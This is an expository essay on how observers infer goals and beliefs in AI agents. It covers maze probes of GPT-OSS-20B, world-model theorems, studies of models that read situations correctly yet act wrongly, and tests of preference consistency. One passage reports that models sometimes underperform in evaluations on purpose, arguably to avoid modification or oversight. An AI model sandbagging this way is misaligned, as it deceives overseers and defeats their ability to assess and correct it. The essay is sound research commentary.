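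Comparing the complexity of explanations is not always enough to choose between them, since "it wants to be in the trap" is at least as simple as "it wants food and thinks it can get out". The wasp's other behaviour favours the second explanation, because a desire for food also explains why wasps visit flowers and return to the nest, while a desire to be trapped does not. Rogers also leaves open how to measure complexity, so he gives no point at which an observer should stop adding beliefs and stop attributing the goal.

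### Reading an agent's map of a maze

An observer who can find a system's picture of the situation by looking inside the system does not have to invent one. Arghal and colleagues tried to find such a picture in GPT-OSS-20B. They generated ten mazes for each combination of five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and six wall densities, from an open room to a maze with no loops. The model attempted each maze ten times, choosing one step at a time. It received the whole maze as text before each step, so if its picture was wrong, it had misread information it had been given.

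The model chose worse moves in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

To find out how the model represented each maze, the researchers recorded its internal activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every square produced a "cognitive map". The best probes labelled about 70% of squares correctly. The maps were blurred, because the probes often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, and they did poorly on walls. Even in the largest mazes, the most likely positions for the agent and the goal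 were on average less than two steps from the real ones.

The researchers then worked out the best moves twice, once on the real maze and once on the decoded map.

| Wall density | Moves that were right on the real maze | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open room) | 100% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
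| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (no loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five maze sizes, 82.5% of moves were right on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If they are right, the model often acted like the robot that drives to the kitchen because it expects its dock to be there.

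### Whose mistakes the maps contain

The conclusion depends on the decoded map being the model's own picture. The results give a reason to doubt this, because the moves fitted the real maze (86.9% on average) better than the decoded map (82.5%). If an agent chooses by its own picture, its moves should fit that picture at least as well as they fit the world. According to an appendix to the paper, moves that were wrong on the decoded map were also right on the real maze 86.6% of the time in the smallest mazes and 61.1% in the largest. Either the model kept choosing badly by its own picture and happened to be right, or, more likely, the probe misread the model.

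Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they judged each move against the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real maze. But adding positions also gives any move more chances to fit, so this improvement would need to be compared with chance.

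The 57.9% also needs a baseline, and neither the paper nor its appendices provide one. In an open room, moving left is a best move whenever the goal is to the left, so if the agent and goal were placed at random, any given move would be a best move a little under half the time. A maze with no loops has only one shortest route, so on a random map a given move would be best about a quarter of the time. By this rough standard, the figures above 80% in the sparse mazes are impressive, but the 37.4% in the densest ones is not. Decoded maps are not random, however, so a fair baseline would distort the real mazes at random, by as much as the probes did, and count how many wrong moves became right.

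The average also gives equal weight to mazes with few mistakes and mazes with many. Weighting the densities by their error rates gives about 51%, and weighting the sizes the same way gives about 63% (assuming equal numbers of moves in each group). The evidence for misreading is weakest in the densest mazes, where a third of the model's moves were wrong.

Another difficulty is that the main probes read the activations before the model had reasoned about its move, and it could have corrected its picture by rereading the maze as it reasoned. Probes applied after reasoning do not help much, because the maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers think the model may have switched from representing the maze to representing its next step.

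Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the activations affected behaviour. They moved the agent or the goal so that the best moves changed, then copied activations from the altered maze into a run on the original. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers together did, but only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. The information guiding the model may be spread over many layers, as they suggest. But their probes have less support than those for Othello-GPT, where editing the represented board changed the moves.

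### A good map used badly

A system may have a true picture of the world even when it behaves as if it had a false one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examined transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. The models had to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. They were good at finding short routes but did worse when the researchers forced them to take detours, and when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, it was incoherent. These results suggested that the models had misunderstood the city.

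*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside one of these models, which had learned from random walks. Interventions on the map showed that the model used it to navigate. The errors must therefore have come from how the model located itself on the map or chose its route. Losing its place would still be a failure of identification, but choosing a bad route from a known place would be a failure of evaluation. The original researchers could not have distinguished these failures by looking only at the routes.

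The maze agent may be similar. In follow-up work with the same language model, Okcu and colleagues found that the model's activations often represent the situation more reliably than its behaviour suggests. This is evidence against blaming most of the agent's failures on misreading the situation.

### The useless key

Misreading might also explain why the model picked up the key in 17% of runs with no door to unlock. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, but they also explained that a key unlocks doors and that the agent must collect it first.

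The model collected the key every time there was a door, so if it had consistently believed it needed the key, it would have collected it more than 17% of the time when there was no door. At most, it misread the maze occasionally. Otherwise, it chose badly or had some preference for keys.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an earlier case of an unintended goal of this kind. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, but not for collecting keys. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected as many keys as it could and only sometimes visited chests.

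GPT-OSS-20B behaved less consistently, but its behavior in another maze experiment fits a weak attraction to keys. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It may therefore take a key when doing so adds no distance and usually leave it when it would require a detour. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress the association.

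The probes cannot show whether the model misread the situation, because they had no category for keys. Williams's example suggests testing this by telling the model that the maze has no doors. If it then ignores the key, it had misread the situation. If it still makes detours, the explanation lies in how it chooses or in its goals.

### How wrong a competent system can be

GPT-OSS-20B performed poorly in the densest mazes, which is partly why it didn't need an accurate picture of them. A system that succeeds at many different tasks needs a more accurate picture. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how wrong such a system can be about the effects of its actions.

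The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts any goal that is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

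In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose that a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time. The observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can signal left and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or signal right and have it open more than k times. A perfect agent signals right when k is 6, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. It signals left when k is 7, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. The observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about 70% of the time.

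The observer can repeat this for every action in every state and so recover the probabilities of all their effects. If P is the true probability of an effect and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the sticky door, an agent with δ = 0.1 gives an estimate within 0.22 of the true value if it can handle goals of depth 11, and within 0.07 if it can handle goals of depth 101. Even an agent that does a tenth as well as possible (δ = 0.9) gives an estimate within 0.07 if it performs that well on goals of depth 901. A system that is competent at long tasks therefore cannot be badly wrong about the common effects of its actions.

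The agent can still be wrong about rare effects. If an effect has a probability of 0.001, the bound on the error for an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 is about 0.005, so the agent's choices could fit a probability of zero or one more than five times the true value. The theorem also does not apply to the wasp, because a trap with no way out breaks the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other.

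Short-sighted agents are a further exception. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action can achieve, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the probability of any particular effect. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A system that performs well on one-step goals may therefore have a very inaccurate picture of what its actions do.

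### Relaxing the assumptions

Real agents do not meet the requirement to perform adequately on every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and all of them failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Nayebi (2026) has since proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that good average performance is enough, even for agents that choose partly at random. He also covers agents that cannot see the whole situation, which must remember enough to distinguish situations that call for different bets.

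Nayebi stresses that a competent agent need only make the distinctions that its tasks test. A coding agent that succeeds at every programming task may still misjudge how its users will react to a message, if none of its tasks depend on predicting their reactions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the situation and act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose a side of each bet would do at least half as well as possible and reveal nothing. But he notes that the bets test little except whether the agent knows which side is more likely to succeed, since after its first step it can succeed by moving at random. His result also requires goals that refer to the real state of the world, because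 an agent whose goals refer only to its observations can be optimal without knowing the world behind them. This matters for a language model that aims to produce text a user will approve of, because the user may approve of a false answer.

Richens and colleagues show that an agent's choices contain information about what its actions do, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. Their theorem also assumes that the agent always sees the current state, so it limits how wrong the agent can be about the effects of its actions, but not about where it is. A maze agent could know that moving left takes it one square left and still be mistaken about its position.

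One variant of the theorem covers systems that misread the situation. If an agent chooses nearly as well as possible by its own model of the world, true or not, the same procedure recovers that model with the same bound on the error. An observer who sets the goals can therefore learn the agent's false beliefs from its behaviour, provided that the agent adopts those goals and acts consistently on its beliefs. Such bets could show where GPT-OSS-20B takes the walls to be, which the probes read poorly.

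## Systems that read the situation correctly but choose badly

An agent's choices reveal what it believes only if it acts on those beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner might want to recharge, know that its dock is in the study, and still drive to the kitchen. As Stich pointed out against Dennett, people go on ascribing desires to one another after mistakes like this, so one bad choice hardly shows that an agent lacks a goal. But if a robot never acted on its supposed desires, nobody would have a reason to think it had any. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Christopher Cherniak drew the line between these extremes in different places.

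### Davidson on weakness of will

Davidson held that beliefs and desires come in large sets that mostly fit together. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he argues that a creature cannot wonder whether a gun is loaded unless it has many other connected beliefs, though he does not insist on any particular list. An observer works out what someone wants by finding desires that make sense of what they do, given what they believe. If most of a creature's actions made no sense given the proposed beliefs and desires, the observer would have no reason to propose those rather than others. So Davidson thought that irrationality is possible only as an exception in a mostly rational agent.

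Davidson still had to explain how a mostly rational agent can knowingly choose the worse option. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), a man in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He weighs his health against his comfort and concludes that, for once, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway. This seems impossible if people most want to do what they judge best, and do what they most want when they are free to.

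Davidson's solution is that the man makes two different judgements. He judges that staying in bed is better given all his reasons. This does not imply that staying in bed is better, just as a falling barometer indicates that rain is likely without implying that it will rain. The man can therefore also judge, without contradiction, that brushing is better, and he acts on that judgement. He has a reason to brush, but no reason to let it override his other reasons. Davidson says he breaks the "principle of continence", the principle that people should act on the judgement that takes all their available reasons into account.

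The vacuum cleaner could fail in the same way if the kitchen were nearer and it gave some weight to short trips, and it would still want to dock. But if on every trip it drove away from the room where it expected the dock, an interpreter who followed Davidson would conclude that it wanted to avoid the dock, or would stop ascribing desires to it. On his view, a system can have a goal despite occasional lapses, but not if it hardly ever acts on that goal.

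### Cherniak's minimal rationality

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak holds that an agent must do some, but not necessarily all, of what its beliefs and desires make appropriate. He says the same about the inferences it should draw. No finite creature would have beliefs if having them required drawing all of those inferences. For example, a computer checking the consistency of beliefs built from 138 simple statements by trying every combination of true and false would need longer than the universe has existed, even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. But having beliefs must require some rationality, because otherwise we couldn't predict anything by ascribing them.

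Cherniak describes a man who holds a lit match to a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. The man knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match is burning, and he doesn't want to die, but he doesn't connect these facts. In the terms used here, he fails at identification, because he doesn't realise what his action will cause. A tester who asked him about each fact separately would wrongly conclude that he had understood his situation.

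Cherniak gives no number for "some". Presumably it must be more than chance would produce, since a robot that chose between two rooms at random would pick the right one half the time. On his view, a machine that does better than chance can still be said to have a goal, even if it often reads the situation correctly but chooses badly and nobody can find a reason for its lapses.

### Correct calculations followed by poor choices

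In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma2 27B, an older Google model, a set of buttons with different average payouts and asked it to earn as much as possible in 50 presses. A good player sometimes has to press an unfamiliar button in case it pays better than the current favourite. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried buttons. The researchers told the model to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose.

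The model correctly worked out which button had the highest score 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. These two buttons can differ only when the model has never pressed the highest-scoring one. The model was therefore avoiding untried buttons rather than ignoring its calculations in general. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the algorithm.

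This resembles Davidson's example, because the model had some reason for its choice, a reward it had already seen, but its own calculation favoured another option. Gemma2 2B, a smaller model, behaved more like Thorndike's cats. It tended to choose the button that appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards.

*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a three-option version of the test with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model identified the best option at only 13.7% of steps, and chose it at 41.6% of those steps. Random choice would have picked it a third of the time, so even a correct calculation had little influence on what the model did. But the model's main problem was the calculation itself.

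### How often wrong actions follow correct reading

Much stronger systems also choose badly after reading the situation correctly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, October 2026) compared 18 systems. Fourteen were "System One" models, which pick an agent's next action from a list in one step and write no reasoning. Three were ordinary language models that the researchers used the same way. The last was GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering.

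The researchers used 19,663 situations, mostly from simulated households, text games and customer-service tasks. They asked each system which action to take next, along with factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded and what the agent was holding. The systems answered each question without seeing the other questions or their own answers to them.

| System | Situations with every fact right | Wrong action when every fact was right | Wrong action when some fact was wrong | Share of wrong actions that followed correct reading |
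|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B (small open model) | 60.0% | 30.7% | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| JEV (commercial System One model) | 83.3% | 20.8% | 38.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B (open language model) | 88.8% | 17.2% | 32.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.1 (reasoning model) | 94.3% | 10.5% | 29.9% | 85.2% |

For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came after the system had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that when strong systems fail, they have typically read the situation correctly and then acted wrongly.

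The last column understates how much correct reading matters. Strong systems read almost everything correctly, so most of their errors would follow a correct reading even if reading made no difference. In that case, 94.3% of GPT-6.1's errors would have followed a correct reading, but only 85.2% did. GPT-6.1 was nearly three times as likely to act wrongly when it had misread something as when it hadn't.

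Some of the actions scored as wrong were as good as the accepted ones. The researchers had fixed the acceptable actions in advance, and later searched three of the simulators for every equally good action. Among the actions scored as errors when GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly, 34% were optimal in the household simulator, 64% in a grid world and 96% in a text game. The real failure rate is therefore lower than the rate in the table, especially for the strongest system.

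The remaining errors are systematic. Fourteen of the fast systems chose correctly more than half the time, but all fourteen chose wrongly in the same 141 situations despite answering every factual question correctly. If each system's errors were random, the expected number of such situations would be zero.

### When the facts settle the action

When a system answers questions about its situation correctly but then acts wrongly, this shows a bad choice only if the answers are enough to determine what to do. Someone may know that a robot is holding a mug and that its last move succeeded without knowing where the mug belongs. Li and colleagues call a set of questions sufficient if all situations with the same correct answers have at least one right action in common.

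They then built 1,200 situations that meet this condition. Each contained a record of events and a list of four rules, and the system had to apply the first rule whose condition held. The strongest systems answered the relevant factual questions almost perfectly, but their choices depended heavily on how they received the facts:

| What the system received | JEV chose correctly | Qwen3.8-27B chose correctly |
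|---|---|---|
| The record of events | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| The record and a list of irrelevant facts | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| The record and a list of the relevant facts | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| The record and the system's own factual answers | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| A list of the facts without the record | 100% | 99.4% |

Both systems could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when they had to do both at once. About half of JEV's errors came from skipping a rule that applied and using a later one that also applied. Most of the others came from acting on something true but irrelevant. When ordinary code applied the rules to JEV's factual answers, it got 99.6% right.

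Not every model had this problem. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the record alone. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 92.8% of the time, but it had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so its main problem here was misreading the facts.

Earlier language models had similar trouble combining steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that a small Llama 3 model failed 20% to 100% of combined problems, depending on the task, even when it could solve each step separately. The failure rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same generation that reasons before answering.

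Li and colleagues ran another experiment that resembles the contingency tests psychologists give to rats. They edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases. By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, an action that stays the same when the decisive fact changes is not goal-directed, even if the system can report the change.

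In household tasks, JEV often lacked a plan. Giving it the relevant facts improved its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching a particular object, improved accuracy by 16.3 points. In 37% of its errors, however, JEV named the right sub-goal when asked separately but did not pursue it.

### Correct diagnosis and costly responses

The same pattern appears over longer tasks. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four language models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and supplier failure, from unreliable signs. Each week the model placed an order and explained what it thought was happening, and another model checked which problems the explanation named.

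The researchers scored each model between a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs and a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer the hidden conditions from the same signs:

skill = (cost of simple rule − model's cost) / (cost of simple rule − cost of Bayesian program)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the Bayesian program saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26. All four models noticed 84–88% of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their average skill was 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, Grok and DeepSeek would have done better to ignore the signs and follow the simple rule.

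Deb and Krishnan attribute the difference to how the models acted, not to what they knew. That is only partly right if identification includes knowing what one's actions would cause. In the run above, Claude correctly reported that the port was congested but ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit. Many of those units were stuck behind the congestion, and it ended up with four weeks of empty shelves. It had misjudged what would happen if it did not order. The Bayesian program also knew the exact probabilities that governed the hidden conditions, while the models had only a verbal description. DeepSeek's response to a two-week canal closure is a clearer case of bad choice. It ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week.

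### Correcting for what a system can do

A system may also perform badly because it can do no better. MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares a system with random guessing, so a clumsy system that tries hard scores low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a system with its own capabilities instead:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc*] − E[R_π₀])

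E[R_π] is the system's average result, and E[R_π₀] is the average result of random choices. Max E[R_πc*] is the best average result a system with the same capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task designed by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations in which they add errors of this size to the true heights and choose the pair of blocks that seems tallest.

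Suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 8 cm high, so the possible two-block towers are 19, 18 and 17 cm. Random choices average 18 cm. If the model's measuring ability would let it pick the best pair 90% of the time and the second-best pair otherwise, it could average 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 18 = 18.9 cm. In the actual task it measures each block only once and picks the best pair 75% of the time, the second-best 20% and the worst 5%, for an average of 18.7 cm. Its score is (18.7 − 18) / (18.9 − 18) = 0.78. A model with poorer measuring skills that could average at most 18.7 cm would score 1 if it reached that average, although its towers would be no better.

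In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since overtaken by newer ones. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were consistent with a score of 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

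A low score need not mean that a model lacked motivation, because the larger task also requires it to combine several skills. Li and colleagues found that models can fail at this even when they can perform each skill separately. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together. They also found that the Gemini models generally did better when led through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the conversation's length was not the main problem. But with this guidance, a model does not have to combine the steps itself. The models may also have had the goal of keeping their answers short, since developers often train them to do so.

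### Four explanations of a poor choice

When a system understands its situation and still chooses badly, it may have no goal of the kind the observer supposed, a weak goal, or a different goal. It may also have the right goal but fail to turn its decision into action. These explanations predict different responses to an experiment:

| Explanation | What an experimenter should observe |
|---|---|
| No goal | Changing the outcome's value, or what leads to it, makes no difference to what the system does |
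| Weak goal | The system does better when the stakes are higher or the better option takes less effort |
| Different goal | The errors consistently serve some other outcome, and stop when that outcome is no longer available |
| Failure between decision and act | The system does better when it sees its own conclusions, or when code carries them out, with the stakes unchanged |

JEV's results on the rule lists fit the last explanation. Its own answers were enough to correct most of its errors, without anyone giving it a further reason to succeed.

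GPT-6.1's mistakes in customer service look more like the result of a different goal. When the expected action was to make a change, usually one the customer had just confirmed, it wrote to the customer again instead in 16.7% of cases, compared with 2.8% to 7.0% for four other strong systems. It was also better than those systems at recognising when a reply was the right step. It seems to have given more weight to caution than the scoring did.

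A model with a hidden goal could choose badly on purpose. Arghal and colleagues note that models sometimes underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Such a model should do better when it has no reason to think anyone is testing it, whereas a model that cannot combine facts should do equally badly either way.

Testing for a weak goal is harder. Everitt and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to build towers, telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even when encouraged, it fell far short of what its capabilities allowed.

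Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried a similar approach with seven models on essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. AI judges that were not told which prompt had produced which text preferred texts written after an appeal for effort in 76.8% of comparisons. The appeal clearly helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. But promising to fund an outcome the model had ranked highly, instead of one it had ranked low, made no clear difference. The judges preferred the text written for the highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons.

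The models could therefore do better than they usually did, but offering them something they seemed to prefer did not improve their performance. Perhaps the appeal for effort worked as an instruction about what kind of text to produce, without making success matter more to the model. It also made the texts longer, adding about 66 words to incident reports, for example. If such an appeal makes an agent write more reasoning before it acts, it could equally help a model that has trouble combining facts, so an experimenter who wants to isolate a weak goal should keep the amount of reasoning the same.

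Davidson and Cherniak could accept that a system with any of the last three problems has goals, if enough of its other behaviour makes sense. A system with a different goal has not failed at evaluation.

### Whether written reasoning shows what a system identified

Researchers often conclude that a model understood its situation because its written reasoning describes the situation correctly. Okcu and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning relates to its actions in a maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. The average probability it gave to the move it would eventually make rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

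The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also find where the model committed to a move in its text. In 99.87% of these, the model's preference had settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model may therefore have in effect already chosen a move before it writes a sentence announcing its decision.

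The model's written reasoning did influence its choices, although the part that explained a choice often came too late to have produced it. When the researchers gave the model the reasoning from a different decision, it mostly chose the move that fitted that reasoning rather than its own maze. Adding one sentence in favour of its second choice usually made it switch, and did so in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure of its first.

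Correct descriptions also did little to prevent bad moves. In three cases the researchers examined, when asked separately, the model reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. Its preferred move switched from good to bad 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of its reports about the maze stayed correct.

Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's belief-action gap, their measure of failed evaluation. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, although the model's picture of the maze, as read from its activations, became less precise. This would mean that reasoning improved the model's use of its picture more than the picture itself. But the estimates of the gap are rough, because the researchers had to infer the model's values from its moves. Those inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing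 among the four possible moves would get 25%.

A model may also keep track of a problem that it never mentions in its written reasoning, so Deb and Krishnan treat its stated beliefs as a lower bound on what it knows. A correct statement is therefore good evidence that the model had the information, but weaker evidence that the model used it. A researcher can test whether it did by changing only that statement in the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes.

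## Whether language models' choices are consistent enough to show preferences

Judging whether a system has chosen badly requires an assumption about what it prefers. Economists infer preferences from choices alone, without assuming anything about what goes on inside the chooser. If the choices obey certain consistency rules, an observer can represent them as maximising a utility function. Researchers have tested whether many language models' choices obey these rules, and their results conflict.

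### The rules of consistency

Completeness requires a chooser, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, to prefer A to C. Independence requires preferences to carry over to gambles, so someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, as long as the other 70% brings the same thing either way.

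Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner would rather clean the kitchen than the study, the study than the hall, and the hall than the kitchen. No utility function fits these choices, because the kitchen's number would have to be both higher and lower than the hall's. The cycle also makes the robot easy to exploit. If it will give up a little battery charge for each swap to a room it prefers, someone can lead it from the hall to the study, then to the kitchen and back to the hall, leaving it where it started with less charge.

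With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to produce a ranking, and any numbers that preserve the ranking can serve as utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if choices between gambles also satisfy independence and a technical condition called continuity, the chooser always maximises the expected value of some utility function.

Passing the test shows that a utility function fits the choices, but not that the system pursues anything. A program that always picks the word that comes first in the alphabet is perfectly consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models which of two US cities has more people. A model that knew all the populations would rank the cities flawlessly, but that wouldn't show that it wanted cities to be large.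 An observer needs separate evidence that a ranking guides what the system does.

### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

Many later studies start from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only allowed answers. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times.

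They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness in the answers. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

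The fitted function predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, which appeared in less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three pairwise choices are cycles. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness, although a complete ranking can contain ties.

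The researchers also offered the models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as it should be if the model satisfies independence. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

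The basic result holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, on four topics, including countries and public policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the lowest accuracy for any model on any topic was 88.9%.

### Neutral answers, order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but on a five-point scale it chose the neutral midpoint in every comparison.

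This does not quite show that the original preferences were an artefact. The model may have learned in training to call all lives equal, and a person who sincerely says the same may still lean one way whenever forced to choose. But the ten-to-one figure is less striking than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives in each country with the curve U = a ln N + b. If a is the same for two countries, a rate of ten to one means their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. When a model hardly responds to the number of lives, a is small, so a slight lean towards one country can produce that rate.

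In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers to these abstract questions were one of those two. Allowing them made the remaining answers a better guide to what the models chose in 3,000 moral dilemmas that forced a choice. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that models have firm preferences between some values and hardly any between others, and that forced choices mix the two. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the correlation fell to zero or below.

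"Depends" is a sensible answer to a vague question, but it doesn't mean the same thing as indifference, and the difference matters for interpreting order effects. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever of the two was option A. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders made utility functions fit much better across many models.

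*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes the harsher view that a model whose choice changes with the order of the options is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference. It tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. In the worst cases, fewer than 10% of answers stayed the same when the order changed.

One could test whether GPT-4o is really indifferent by offering it $3,100 instead of $3,000. If it values the car and $3,000 equally, the extra $100 should make it choose the money. If it has no ranking of the two, it may well keep answering "A". The sums that Mazeika and colleagues tried were too far apart to tell which is true. Another check uses the rule in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that two labels for the same option should be equally likely to be chosen. An experimenter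 can offer a model the same thing as both A and B, and any departure from an even split must be bias.

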